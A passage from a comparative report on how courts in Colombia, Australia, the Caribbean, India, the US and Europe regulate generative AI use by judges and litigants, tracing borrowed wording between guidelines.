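The Court also set out 12 principles that all judges and court staff must apply, and ordered the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which runs the court system, to publish guidance on generative AI within four months of being notified. In a press bulletin, the Corte Constitucional (2024) explained that its warnings also applied to other kinds of proceedings, because there were no official rules yet.

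The Court probably did not work from UNESCO's draft. Its survey of 11 international texts and projects includes UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and its 2023 training toolkit for judges, but omits the draft. Fortune (2024) reported the draft's publication on 8 August, six days after the judgment. However, the Court did hear from Gutiérrez, the draft's first author, and Agneris Sampieri, a Mexican lawyer who had also worked on it. Both belonged to UNESCO's network of experts, and in November 2023 they had trained judges from 18 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

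One link between the Council and UNESCO's project was Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to the Council on digital regulation who contributed to the draft. The Council had also been thinking about AI for some time. In February 2024, 60 people met in its building to discuss AI in the justice system (Universidad de los Andes, 2024). On 13 August, the Council welcomed the judgment as support for an approach it was already building (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). In September, it sent the judgment to judicial staff across the country with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

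On 10 October the Council signed an alliance with UNESCO. Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) set out the guidelines on 16 December. According to its preamble, UNESCO gave continuous feedback and the Council studied the guidelines UNESCO was still preparing. At least one person, Guzmán, had a role with both bodies in 2024. The Colombian guidelines do not name their drafters, so it is unclear whether Gutiérrez or Sampieri wrote any of them.

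### What Colombia took from the draft

The Colombian guidelines are only partly based on UNESCO's draft, although the Victorian Law Reform Commission describes them as based on it. Of their 15 principles, 11 follow the Constitutional Court's list, often under the same names. These include "no substitution of human rationality", a phrase that the UNESCO draft does not use. The remaining four principles correspond to ones in the draft: human rights, governance involving many groups, information security and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reached its output).

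The draft had more influence on the detailed rules. Counting shared three-word sequences doesn't work across two languages, so the evidence has to come from ideas that appear in the same order and unusual phrases that carry over in translation.

| Subject | UNESCO's draft, August 2024 | Colombia's guidelines, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting problems | "suspicion of malfunctioning or potential or likely negative impacts" | "sospecha de un mal funcionamiento o de impactos negativos potenciales o probables" |
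| Choosing a tool | "greater transparency of their training data" | "mayor transparencia de sus datos de entrenamiento" |
| Terms of use | uses that are "not allowed or prohibited" | uses that are "no permitidos y prohibidos" |
| Knowing the tool | "functionalities, strengths, and accuracy" | "funcionalidades, puntos fuertes y precisión" |

The first and third rows are the best evidence. "Potential or likely" is an unusual pair because anything likely is also potential, and "not allowed or prohibited" is redundant. Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen both phrases independently.

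UNESCO's draft quotes its definition of generative AI from a 2024 information note by a CEPEJ working group, and adds the words "Computational systems" before the quotation. Colombia's definition starts with "Sistemas computacionales" and continues with a translation of the CEPEJ passage. The Council credited both organisations for its definitions in general, but the first two words suggest that it took this one from UNESCO.

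Copying may also have gone the other way. Gutiérrez and Guzmán both worked in Colombia, and the Council held workshops on its guidelines throughout 2024. Some phrases in UNESCO's English draft may have originated in Spanish in Bogotá. The publication dates don't rule this out, since they show only which text came out first.

The Council made several of UNESCO's recommendations stricter. UNESCO's draft recommends that judges name the AI tools and versions they used and put AI-generated text in quotation marks. Colombian judges whose use of generative AI affects a decision must also record the provider, the date and the prompts, and declare that they read, understood and accepted the terms of use. The draft warns against typing personal data into outside tools, and Colombia's guidelines add that staff should avoid the free versions of commercial chatbots altogether. The Council also ignored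 UNESCO's objection to the word "hallucinations", which the Court had used, and formally defined it.

The guidelines combine several sources, which left at least one conflict between their articles. Under one article, judges should avoid using AI to solve legal problems. Another permits AI to analyse and help decide cases that raise standard, recurring legal problems, as long as judges take special care over transparency, responsibility and privacy. The two could conflict when, for example, a judge uses AI to help with one of many identical pension claims.

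Colombia's judges and court staff must comply with the guidelines, which are only advisory for everyone else. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) called Colombia the first country to implement UNESCO's draft guidelines. The institute's updated page, *Colombia* (2026), omits the word "draft", so Colombia now seems to have implemented the final version, which UNESCO released a year after Colombia acted.

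UNESCO's text gained force in Colombia because the Constitutional Court had ordered the Council to write rules for the whole court system within four months. That deadline gave the Council a strong reason to use an existing text, even an unfinished one. Without UNESCO, the Council would still have had to issue binding guidelines, and the Court's principles would still have supplied most of their general principles. But the guidelines might not have included some of the duties of administrators, such as preferring AI tools that have undergone an impact assessment.

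When a body adopts a draft, later corrections do not carry over, as with Mississippi's borrowing from the American Bar Association. Under Colombia's guidelines, at least, a unit of the Council is responsible for updating the practical recommendations, and judges are asked to report when the guidelines need changing.

### The final UNESCO text

UNESCO missed its November 2024 target for its AI guidelines for courts and tribunals by more than a year. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites a draft dated May 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025), the official launch was set for 4 December 2025 at a conference in London.

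The final text has 15 principles, up from 13 in the draft. UNESCO could have reached 15 by splitting existing principles rather than adding new duties. The draft's first principle, on human rights, contained separate points on fairness, discrimination, fair procedure and personal data, and its seventh covered both accountability and audits. Both versions follow the principles with recommendations for judicial organisations and for individual judges. The draft already included human oversight and audits, which Digital Watch picked out as central to the final version.

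UNESCO's final guidelines seem to add periodic assessment of how members of the judiciary use AI, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The draft called for courts to evaluate the AI systems but included no similar review of the people using them. The addition is sensible, since most of the known failures came from people who trusted a chatbot too much.

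Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) described UNESCO's text as the world's first comprehensive guidelines on AI in courts, though that depends on what counts as comprehensive. CEPEJ had published principles for AI in judicial systems seven years earlier, and it adopted its own guidelines on generative AI at a meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025, just as UNESCO was launching its text.

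UNESCO also spreads its advice through training. Digital Watch reported that, by UNESCO's own count, its programme for judges has trained more than 36,000 people in 160 countries. In May 2026, Turkey's council of higher education (YÖK, 2026) announced a free online course for judges by UNESCO and the University of Oxford and circulated the guidelines with it.

Training and rule-writing can go together, as in Paraguay. In its 2024 article on the Colombian judgment, UNESCO announced that it would next train judges in Paraguay with the country's Supreme Court. That court has since adopted an AI policy with UNESCO's support, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The policy limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when AI influences proceedings. Judges who have taken UNESCO's course already know its vocabulary, which probably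 makes UNESCO's text the easiest to adopt.

### CEPEJ's charter and Spain's policy

CEPEJ adopted its charter on the ethics of AI in judicial systems in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT. At that time the main concern was software that searched case law, predicted outcomes or estimated whether a defendant would reoffend. The charter has five principles:

1. AI tools must be compatible with fundamental rights.
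2. They must not create or worsen discrimination.
3. They must use certified sources and run in a secure environment.
4. Their methods must be open to outside audit.
5. Their users must be informed and stay in control of their own choices.

In an appendix, CEPEJ sorted uses of AI into four groups. It encouraged search engines for case law, and wanted considerable precautions for tools that suggest compensation in civil disputes. It wanted more research before anyone used AI to profile judges or predict their decisions. It had the "most extreme reservations" about using algorithms to profile individuals in criminal cases.

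Colombia's Constitutional Court reproduced the charter's principles and its four groups of uses in its 2024 judgment. The Superior Council's guidelines then sorted permitted uses into three groups by the care they require. The Council may have borrowed the idea of grouping uses this way from the charter, although its groups contain different tasks.

Spain's Ministry of Justice adopted the charter more directly. Its 2024 policy on AI in the administration of justice incorporates all five principles, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission reports. The charter only stated principles, so the ministry added rules on who is responsible for developing, using, checking and auditing AI systems. It also added examples of uses, ranging from permitted to prohibited. The strictest category in CEPEJ's charter was uses that call for extreme reservations, but the ministry could go further because it has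 authority over its own staff and suppliers. Spanish judges answer to a different body, the General Council of the Judiciary, which has issued its own instruction.

CEPEJ's next text, the 2025 guidelines on generative AI, also had a Spanish contributor. The only outside expert it credits is Javier Ercilla García, a Spanish judge. There is no sign that he worked on the ministry's policy, but Spain had already turned the charter into rules, so it was a natural place for CEPEJ to look for help.

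The new guidelines keep the charter in force and add more practical advice. Their main addition is a "principle of subsidiarity", under which a court should first identify a problem and then consider ordinary software, using generative AI only if the alternatives work less well. Courts should test a system in stages, measure the results and be able to abandon it. An AI system's output should never bind a judge, and the state should pay for any damage the system causes. The charter's advice on controlling AI tools concerned the individual user, but the 2025 guidelines also call for public authorities to control the data and the computers.

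Most European courts that use generative AI are far from that goal. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its member states, and 46% of the 33 that replied said their courts used generative AI. Of these, 74% reported standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% reported customised tools, though a country could report both. The guidelines treat general-purpose products as only a first step towards specialised systems. For many of these countries, following the guidelines would mean buying or building new systems, which is much harder than telling judges to check their citations.

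CEPEJ also lists practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as manipulative systems and social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. It suggests that the list can guide countries outside the Act's reach. A rule that is binding in Spain thus becomes soft law, or non-binding guidance, in a country such as Albania.

### American court administrators

The closest American counterpart to CEPEJ is the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that supports state court systems. Its AI Rapid Response Team published guidance for courts on 7 August 2024. The Center also stores guidance written by other bodies, so a drafter can find several examples in one place. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's footnotes link to the Center's copies of three American texts, rather than to the bodies that wrote them: Utah's interim rules for court staff, an ethics opinion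 from the Kentucky Bar and a New York City Bar report on the state's judiciary.

It is harder to tell how much the Center's own guidance influenced state courts. Utah, Connecticut, Maryland and South Dakota had adopted texts for their judges or staff before it appeared, and Delaware, Illinois, Arizona, Nevada, South Carolina and California did so within a year afterward. The guidance may have helped, but courts also had more reason to act as more of their employees used chatbots.

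The most common rule in these policies, that staff may use only approved tools, is older than the guidance. In October 2023 Utah allowed its judges and court staff to use only approved tools, and only for approved purposes. Maryland, South Carolina and Arizona later adopted their own lists of approved tools, and Delaware barred staff from entering non-public information into tools without approval. As an employer, a court can decide which software its staff use, but it has no such control over lawyers, so court rules for lawyers concentrate on checking the finished document.

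California's Judicial Council left more of the choice to the state's 58 superior courts, which vary widely in size. Courts that do not ban generative AI must adopt a policy on it, and Rule 10.430 sets the minimum contents, such as a ban on entering confidential information into public tools and requirements on disclosure. The policy must cover all use by court staff, and judges' use outside deciding cases. For judges' work on cases, Standard 10.80 only recommends similar provisions, probably because the Council was reluctant to regulate how judges reach decisions.

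The Council also offers a model policy that courts can adopt or adapt. It is unclear how many have adopted it unchanged. Sawicki's finding that most superior courts allow generative AI does not show whose wording they used. Comparing entire policies would exaggerate the copying, because the rule requires every policy to cover certain points. It would be better to compare the optional parts, such as examples of suitable tasks or procedures for approving a tool. Small courts with few lawyers on staff have the most reason to adopt the model unchanged.

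California could end up with dozens of different policies, while Colombia has a single text for its whole judiciary. These differences matter less than those between American judges' standing orders, because the policies govern each court's own judges and staff, so a lawyer who practises in ten California counties doesn't have to follow any of them.

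## Which courts ban some uses of AI?

Most courts let people use generative AI and hold them responsible for the result. Courts that ban some uses usually ban using AI to write a witness's evidence or a judge's decision. The Australian state of New South Wales has both bans, and at least six other courts and tribunals there have adopted its text for lawyers and litigants.

### What New South Wales forbids

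Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 21 November 2024. The note bans using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements or character references. It also bans using AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting" a witness's evidence, or otherwise rephrasing it. The stated reason is that these documents "should contain and reflect a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content".

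Each document must also state that AI did none of this. In Manitoba or the Federal Court of Canada, people have to disclose AI use only if they used it, while in New South Wales every witness has to deny it. The court can punish a false denial in an affidavit because it is a lie on oath.

Experts may use AI to draft their reports, but only with the court's permission. They must first name the program and its version, explain the benefit and identify the documents they plan to give it. If the court agrees, the report must show which parts drew on AI and must normally include a record of the prompts and settings.

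The note does not ban AI from written arguments, but the author must verify in the document itself that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case.

The note's definition of generative AI excludes spelling and grammar correction, transcription, ordinary search engines, and legal research software that uses AI to search judgments and legislation. But the note lists Westlaw Precision and Lexis Advance AI, two products from legal publishers, as examples of generative AI. A lawyer who uses one of them has to work out whether it is searching or generating text, which may not be obvious.

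### Bell's reasons and his critics

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' announcement, *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024), reports "a detailed review of practice notes issued in other jurisdictions" and extensive consultation with the state's bar association and law society, but does not name the jurisdictions. Most of the texts in force at the time were more permissive, so the court had presumably seen some of these and chose not to follow them.

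At a briefing for lawyers in December 2024, Bell said that the human element in justice was fundamental and that he preferred "to err on the conservative side" (Neilson, 2024, *‘Not a substitute’*). In a speech to barristers the following August, he said he was "unapologetic" about his court's approach, which he described as more cautious than any other in Australia and "most, if not all, around the world" (Bell, 2025, *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI*).

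Bell listed six concerns: invented material, poor or outdated training data, bias, chatbots that reuse what people type, weak protection for confidential information, and breach of copyright. Courts in New Zealand and England had worried about several of these too, so his reasons for the individual bans explain much better than this list why New South Wales went further.

Bell thought it "wholly uncontroversial" that a witness's evidence should come from the witness. Critics had pointed out that lawyers often shape affidavits heavily. Bell agreed, but distinguished a lawyer who faithfully records what a witness said from one who improperly reformulates it. He argued that lawyers should not reformulate evidence this way, so the court should not let them do it with AI either.

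That is a good argument against distorting evidence, but the ban goes further. A program could turn a recorded interview into an orderly statement without changing its meaning. The ban on rephrasing seems to forbid this, though a lawyer may do the same work by hand. This matters most to people without a lawyer, who may use software to correct their grammar but not to rephrase a clumsy sentence, and the two are hard to tell apart.

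The rule on experts is based on an older principle that experts must set out the steps that led to their opinions, so that the judge can follow those steps and the other side can challenge them. An expert who relied on a chatbot may be unable to explain its reasoning. Bell also described *Kohls v Ellison*, an American case about a law on deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). A Stanford professor who studies misinformation had used GPT-4o to draft a declaration for the court, and the declaration cited two nonexistent academic articles.

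The judges who manage the court's lists said that no expert asked for permission to use AI in the first seven months. Perhaps few wanted to use it, or the paperwork put them off. Some may have used it without asking.

Some of Bell's other worries do not support the ban. He described an English case in which someone obtained an order to enforce a £70 million arbitration award that turned out to be fabricated. Courts have good reason to fear forgery, but a practice note will not deter a forger, who is already breaking the law.

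The most vocal objection was to the limits on confidential documents. The first version of the note barred lawyers from putting certain material into any generative AI program, including material under suppression orders and documents produced under subpoena. Some firms that had built or bought closed systems, which do not share data with outsiders, objected to being treated like users of a public chatbot. Bell replied that information from one case might still appear in another, but he was "open to persuasion" if firms could confine the data to a single case and keep it out of the underlying library.

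Eight weeks later, the text included those conditions. In its notice of the changes, *AI Practice Note* (2025), the Supreme Court of New South Wales called them "minor amendments", which understates their significance.

| Subject | 21 November 2024 | 28 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed or subpoenaed material | Never allowed in a generative AI program | Allowed if the platform is closed, the data serve only that case and no model trains on them |
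| Witness evidence | AI may not generate the content | Same ban, but AI may do work that is "merely preparatory" |
| Checking citations | AI may not do it | AI may not do it alone |
| Translation | Not mentioned | Outside the definition of generative AI |
| Chronologies | Outside the definition | Expressly allowed, subject to the rule on suppressed material |

Only the last change made any part of the rule stricter. The court seems to have started with a strict rule and relaxed it when lawyers showed the problems it caused.

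Bell refused to relax the rule on citations any further, and his examples support that decision. In a Queensland tribunal case, an occupational therapist without a lawyer relied on a 2007 appeal ruling that the judge could not find. When the judge asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT described a significant decision about a suspended solicitor, including the solicitor's arguments, but the case did not exist. In a migration case, a lawyer used Microsoft's Copilot to check research from Claude, and fictitious cases still reached the court.

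The fullest reply to Bell came from Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, who lectured in Bell's court on 18 August 2026. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, went through Bell's concerns about AI without mentioning the practice note. He called the usual argument against AI from invented citations "entirely flawed". He said a lawyer who files false material deserves punishment whether it came from a trainee or a chatbot, so lawyers should check everything. He regarded confidentiality as largely a human problem, and pointed out that people are biased too. He also reported that his colleagues generally found AI-written arguments from people without lawyers better than what such litigants used to file.

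The two judges disagree less about legal research than their statements suggest. New South Wales allows AI in written arguments as long as a person checks them, and Vos wants the same. Vos also has a point that Bell's examples are out of date, since they come from 2025 or earlier and the tools have improved since then.

But Vos did not deal with witnesses, and his reasoning does not easily apply to them. A judge cannot look up whether a witness would have chosen a particular phrase. Better models, if anything, make this problem worse, because a more fluent program produces a more convincing account of something the witness only half remembers.

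Bell opened a review of the practice note in November 2025 and took submissions until 18 December. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance, still listed the note as "currently under review".

### Copies within the state

The same list includes six other New South Wales bodies that have adopted the practice note, five of them in different ways.

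| Body | In force | How it took the text |
|---|---|---|
| District Court | 3 February 2025 | By reference, including future amendments |
| Land and Environment Court | 12 February 2025, replacing a version of 3 February | Its own copy, nearly word for word |
| Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT) | 7 April 2025 | Its own version, with changes for its types of case |
| Personal Injury Commission | 1 January 2026 | Adopted "to the extent practicably possible" |
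| Local Court | 12 January 2026 | By reference, including future amendments |

The Land and Environment Court did not name its source, but its text clearly comes from the Supreme Court's. It has the same doubled word in "the possibility that that underlying database(s)" and the same stray square brackets around a reference to paragraph 13(b). The court did read the text carefully enough to cut a paragraph on professional negligence and work injury claims, along with references to it elsewhere.

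The November version of the Supreme Court's note required experts to identify any parts of their reports that relied on AI if they wrote the reports between the note's issue and its start, a period of more than ten weeks. The Land and Environment Court kept this rule, but it has little effect there because the chief judge signed that court's note on 11 February and it took effect the next day.

NCAT credited the Supreme Court, and its guidelines for its own members also cite Bell's guidelines for judges as their basis. The Personal Injury Commission's *Procedural Direction PIC13* (2026) leaves the most room for argument because parties may disagree about what is practicable.

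The District Court and the Local Court chose the simplest method, which was to adopt the Supreme Court's note by reference. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts that note "as it may from time to time be amended". The chief judge signed the District Court's note on 18 December 2024, while the Supreme Court's November version was current, and the January changes then applied automatically. The Land and Environment Court had to issue a new document nine days after its first, probably to catch up with the same changes.

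A lower court that adopts a higher court's rules by reference avoids the problem Mississippi's bar created when it copied a passage from the American Bar Association, because later corrections to the original would not reach the copy. But the lower court also gives up control. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) is dated 12 December 2025, during Bell's review, so the court committed itself to whatever he decided.

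The text has spread more along lines of authority than by geography. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which reviews Australian federal government decisions, also hears cases in Sydney but did not use SC Gen 23. With the permission of the Federal Court of Australia's Chief Justice, the tribunal's August 2026 direction adapts a practice note that the court had issued in April.

### The Caribbean directions

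Caribbean courts began issuing practice directions on AI eleven days after SC Gen 23 took effect in New South Wales. The Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court, issued the first on 14 February 2025. Turks and Caicos and Belize followed in August, Jamaica in September, and Trinidad and Tobago in July 2026. The table compares their main rules, as summarised by Eperoto and the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, with those of New South Wales.

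| Jurisdiction | Ban on AI in evidence | Must filers disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Affidavits, witness statements and character references; expert reports need permission | No, but witnesses must state that they did not use it |
| Turks and Caicos | Affidavits and witness statements | Yes, with a certificate |
| Belize | None reported | Yes |
| Jamaica | Affidavits, witness statements and expert reports | Yes, with a declaration |
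| Trinidad and Tobago | AI cannot generate evidence | Yes |

Jamaica's ban looks most like the one in New South Wales. A commentary on Mondaq (2024) described the New South Wales rule, SC Gen 23, as prohibiting AI content in "affidavits, witness statements, and expert reports (without leave)". Eperoto's summary of Jamaica's rule lists the same three items in the same order. It is unclear whether Jamaican experts can also ask for permission, since a one-line summary could easily leave that out.

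The disclosure rules seem not to come from New South Wales or the regional court. New South Wales does not ask lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments, and the regional court does not routinely require disclosure. If Jamaica or Turks and Caicos started from one of those two texts, its drafters took the duty to disclose from somewhere else, perhaps from Canada or from American judges' orders.

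The structure of the courts does not help much either. Belize has the most reason to follow the Caribbean Court of Justice, which hears its final appeals, while Turks and Caicos sends its appeals to the Privy Council in London. The directions in Belize and in Trinidad and Tobago cover both judges and litigants, whereas New South Wales issued separate documents for each group. The title used in Turks and Caicos contains the whole of Jamaica's, "Use of Generative AI in Court Proceedings", but the name is so plain that both courts could have chosen it independently.

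The source of the Caribbean bans is therefore unsettled. The summaries give each rule's requirements but not its wording. A ban on AI in affidavits is weak evidence of copying because, if Bell is right that the principle is uncontroversial, other judges could have reached it without reading his note. The wording would be a much better test. Few people would independently write "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting", so finding that phrase in a Caribbean direction would almost prove that the wording came from New South Wales. A sentence shared only among the Caribbean texts would instead suggest a regional model.

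### Bans on judges

Bell issued guidelines for judges on the same day as the practice note. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges in Respect of Use of Generative AI*, the drafters consulted the heads of the state's courts and reviewed recent guidelines from other common law courts (those in countries whose law descends from England's). The guidelines' list of "red flags" for spotting AI in court documents reflects that review, as New Zealand's judges had used the same label a year earlier.

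The restrictions go well beyond New Zealand's advice. Judges should not use generative AI to form their reasons, to assess or analyse evidence beforehand, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. They should not submit any part of a draft to an AI program. They may use generative AI for secondary legal research if they check the results, and staff must tell their judge when they use it.

In England, by contrast, the senior judge Sir Colin Birss uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He suggested that having AI write a ruling from scratch would go too far. The New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) quoted him on another use, in which AI suggests changes to help a judge anonymise a judgment. The two judiciaries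 probably agree that judges should write judgments, but they disagree about whether AI may read one before publication.

Confidentiality would be a strong reason for the New South Wales rule if judges could use only public chatbots, but it is a weaker one where the judiciary runs its own secure system. Bell accepted much the same point for lawyers in January 2025, when he let them put suppressed material into closed platforms, but the guidelines for judges have no such exception. Oddly, a lawyer in Sydney may have AI summarise a trial transcript and use the summary in a written argument, but the judge reading that argument should not use AI to analyse the same transcript. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep judges doing their own thinking. Bell called that critical at the December briefing, although his chief concern there was invented references.

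In India, the Kerala High Court adopted an AI policy for the state's district judges on 19 July 2025, and the Supreme Court released draft national rules in June 2026. Eperoto describes Kerala's policy as binding. Both texts treat AI as an assistant and provide for human supervision, training and audits, but they define prohibited uses differently.

| Text | What AI may not do | Status |
|---|---|---|
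| New South Wales guidelines | Help form reasons, analyse evidence, or edit or proofread a draft judgment | Advice to judges in all the state's courts |
| Kerala policy | Produce findings, orders or judgments | Binding on district courts |
| India's draft national rules | Replace judges in deciding "questions of law, fact or justice" | Draft, June 2026 |

Kerala's clause covers documents, so a district judge who adopts a finding written by a chatbot has probably broken the policy, even after checking it carefully, because AI produced the finding. The national draft instead limits AI's role. According to ThePrint's *AI in courts* (2026), it allows AI only in an "assistive capacity" and makes the judge alone responsible for any decision made with its help. The same judge could argue that the chatbot assisted and that the decision was still human. The draft would then be looser than Kerala's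 policy on the most important point, whether AI may write findings, although the only intended uses ThePrint listed were research, translation and case management.

The similarities between Kerala's policy and the later national draft do not show that the draft was based on it. Both describe AI as "assistive", but the word is common, and almost any judiciary would want a limit on AI judging. ThePrint compared the draft with rules in the European Union, the United States and China, but did not say whether the drafters had used any of them.

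Vos's lecture contains the best argument against relying on the word "assistive". He opposes machine-made decisions unless the parties freely agree to them, but he finds it hard to distinguish them from decisions that a machine only assists. AI can produce advice far faster than a judge can check it. Vos expected that a judge with 1,000 recommendations to get through would be pushed by lack of time and money to approve whatever the machine proposed. The European Union's AI Act addresses this danger by requiring people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but that awareness is unlikely to help a judge who lacks the time to question the recommendations.

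Kerala's rule is harder to erode in this way because a judge who approves an AI-written order breaks it, regardless of workload. But enforcement depends on someone noticing, and an undisclosed AI-written order is hard to detect unless it contains an invented case or, as happened in Spain, the judge forgets to delete the questions.

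## What changes when guidance becomes binding?

The duty to check cited authorities appears in nearly every court's text on AI, so it is the easiest one to follow from advice to rule. Its wording can change in five ways:

1. The verb: whether people "should" check or "must".
2. The people whom the duty covers.
3. The tools that count as AI.
4. The proof of checking that a court can demand.
5. The penalty.

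Victoria, Australia, has the best-documented example. Its Supreme Court published advice in 2024 and a practice note in 2026, and a public inquiry between the two explained most of the choices.

### Victoria's advice

Under the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Guidelines for Litigants* (2024), "AI generated text should be checked" because it might be out of date, incomplete, wrong, based on another country's law, or biased. Whoever signed or filed a document remained responsible for its accuracy, and blaming an AI tool was "unlikely to be an adequate response" to errors. The guidelines mentioned no penalty.

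The court's earlier guidance asked for more openness than the court does now. Under it, parties and their lawyers were ordinarily expected to tell each other when AI had helped with a legal task. They were also expected to tell the court if it needed to know this to judge where a document came from or how much weight to give it. The court encouraged people without a lawyer to name the tool they had used, explaining that this would help a judge assess how much law they knew. It promised to consider their documents on the merits regardless.

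Nobody could enforce the guidelines as they stood, but at least one judge, Justice Elliott, called it "essential" that all litigants and lawyers adhere to them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* describes the criminal case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, in which a defence lawyer used AI to help write joint submissions. The prosecution agreed to the submissions, although they contained invented cases and quotations. The court let the lawyer correct them, but the corrected version cited legislation that did not exist.

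### The Law Reform Commission's inquiry

The Commission, which advises the state's government on changes to the law, carried out what it called the first inquiry by an Australian law reform body into AI in courts. It reported in October 2025 that only 29.1% of the Victorian lawyers who answered a survey that year had read the court's guidelines. The Commission thought a practice note might reach more lawyers, but left the choice of form to the courts.

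The legal difference between the two forms is smaller than their names suggest. The Supreme Court says its practice notes "do not have the force of law", but it expects lawyers to follow them and may consider a failure to do so when it manages a case or decides who pays the costs.

The main dispute in the inquiry was over compulsory disclosure and certification. The Victorian Bar wanted lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI in written submissions and to certify that the author had directly verified the content. The state's civil and administrative tribunal also leaned towards compulsory disclosure, and 68% of the lawyers surveyed favoured it in litigation. The Supreme Court opposed both requirements. Its representatives told the Commission that what matters is whether submissions are helpful and accurate, which a statement about AI use does not show.

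The Commission agreed with the court. Like New York's committee, it thought people may not know when they are using AI, and it expected a general disclosure duty to become box-ticking.

That is a good argument against disclosure but a weak one against certification, because a certificate need not mention AI. Ontario's certificate of authenticity, for example, does not. The Commission recommended something very similar for character references and other unsworn statements. The people making them would verify that the statement is accurate and represents their view, without saying whether AI helped. The Commission presumably saw less need for this in submissions because lawyers already vouch for those by signing them.

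The Commission wanted a checklist instead of a certificate, and recommended that Victoria replicate the one in the Singapore courts' guide. It also wrote a model text showing how the new guidelines might look.

### The practice note of May 2026

On 14 May, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued a practice note that replaced the guidelines and took most of its wording from that model.

| | Guidelines, May 2024 | Commission's model, October 2025 | Practice note, May 2026 |
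|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Text "should be checked" | Users "must personally verify any AI output" | Content "must be verified with meaningful human control", but the detailed steps are things users "should" do |
| People | Lawyers and litigants, with some advice for witnesses | Lawyers, litigants, and lay and expert witnesses | Same as the model |
| Tools | AI-generated text | All AI, with a checklist for generative AI | Same as the model |
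| Proof | None, though parties ordinarily tell each other about AI use | Be ready to identify the AI passages and explain how someone checked them | Same as the model |
| Penalty | None stated | For lawyers, referral to the regulator or an order to pay costs | Possible costs orders for anyone who files an inaccurate document; referral and personal costs orders for lawyers |

The duty became stricter in four of the five respects. The fifth, proof, became stricter in one way and looser in another. Court users must now be able to explain their checking if the court asks, but the expectation that parties will ordinarily tell each other about AI use has gone, so a lawyer who uses ChatGPT and checks everything now complies fully without disclosing it.

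The main duty also no longer covers bias, which in 2024 was one of the five faults to check for. Users must now ensure that AI content is current, complete, accurate and applicable to Victoria, but they need only "be alert to" the risk of bias. This is probably realistic, because users can look up a case but have no database that shows whether a summary is slanted.

The Supreme Court of Victoria's note omits the Commission's proposal that authors verify unsworn statements. The court had told the inquiry that it preferred to keep the existing practice for affidavits and witness statements. It presented the new documents as following the Commission's review, but on proof of checking the Commission had largely adopted the court's own view, so its endorsement gives the result little independent support.

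### Where the stricter words came from

Several of the note's firmest phrases come from foreign texts the Commission collected. The phrase "verified with meaningful human control" is from a notice three Alberta courts issued in October 2023, and the requirement to identify "the specific portions" of a document that AI produced is from Singapore.

The Law Society of Scotland advised that solicitors "should still exercise oversight and verify the accuracy and suitability" of generative AI output. The Commission's model has the same words with "must" in place of "should", and the practice note kept them. From "exercise" to the end of the sentence, the Scottish and Victorian versions share 11 of 17 distinct three-word sequences, a score of 0.65. Advice from a professional body in Edinburgh thus became a duty in Melbourne because an advisory commission, which cannot bind anyone, changed one word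 before any Victorian court was involved.

The Singapore checklist is a useful test of the scoring method because the copying is documented. One item warns that asking an AI tool whether a source exists "is not sufficient verification". The scores below compare three versions of that sentence, starting from "it is not".

| Versions compared | Shared runs | Distinct runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
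| Singapore and the Commission's model | 17 | 37 | 0.46 |
| Commission's model and Victoria's practice note | 15 | 33 | 0.45 |
| Singapore and Victoria's practice note | 10 | 42 | 0.24 |

Two rounds of light editing halved the score, so a reader who had only the Singapore and Victorian texts might think the similarity was a coincidence.

The court added its own exception, which lets users check AI output against "original source material housed within a GenAI tool". Legal publishers now put chatbots into the same products that hold the judgments, so without the exception a lawyer who opened the real judgment in such a product might seem to be breaking the rule.

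### Other Australian courts

The Federal Court of Australia started with less guidance than Victoria had. In its April 2025 *Notice to the Profession*, the court said it expected people to use generative AI responsibly and to disclose that use if a judge or registrar required them to. It reminded parties that they were responsible for what they tendered, but left the checking of citations for later.

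A year later, under the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), the court "expects that the responsible person will have confirmed" that legal authorities exist and support the proposition, that evidence exists and is likely to be admissible, and that chronologies are accurate. The responsible person is whoever the court's rules already require the document to name as its preparer, so the court can hold someone accountable without a new form.

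The Federal Court also went further than Victoria on evidence. People must disclose at the start of a document if AI summarised or analysed information a witness relies on, or if it made an image or recording. The court says it requires this partly to help it review the practice note, so the duty is also a way to collect data.

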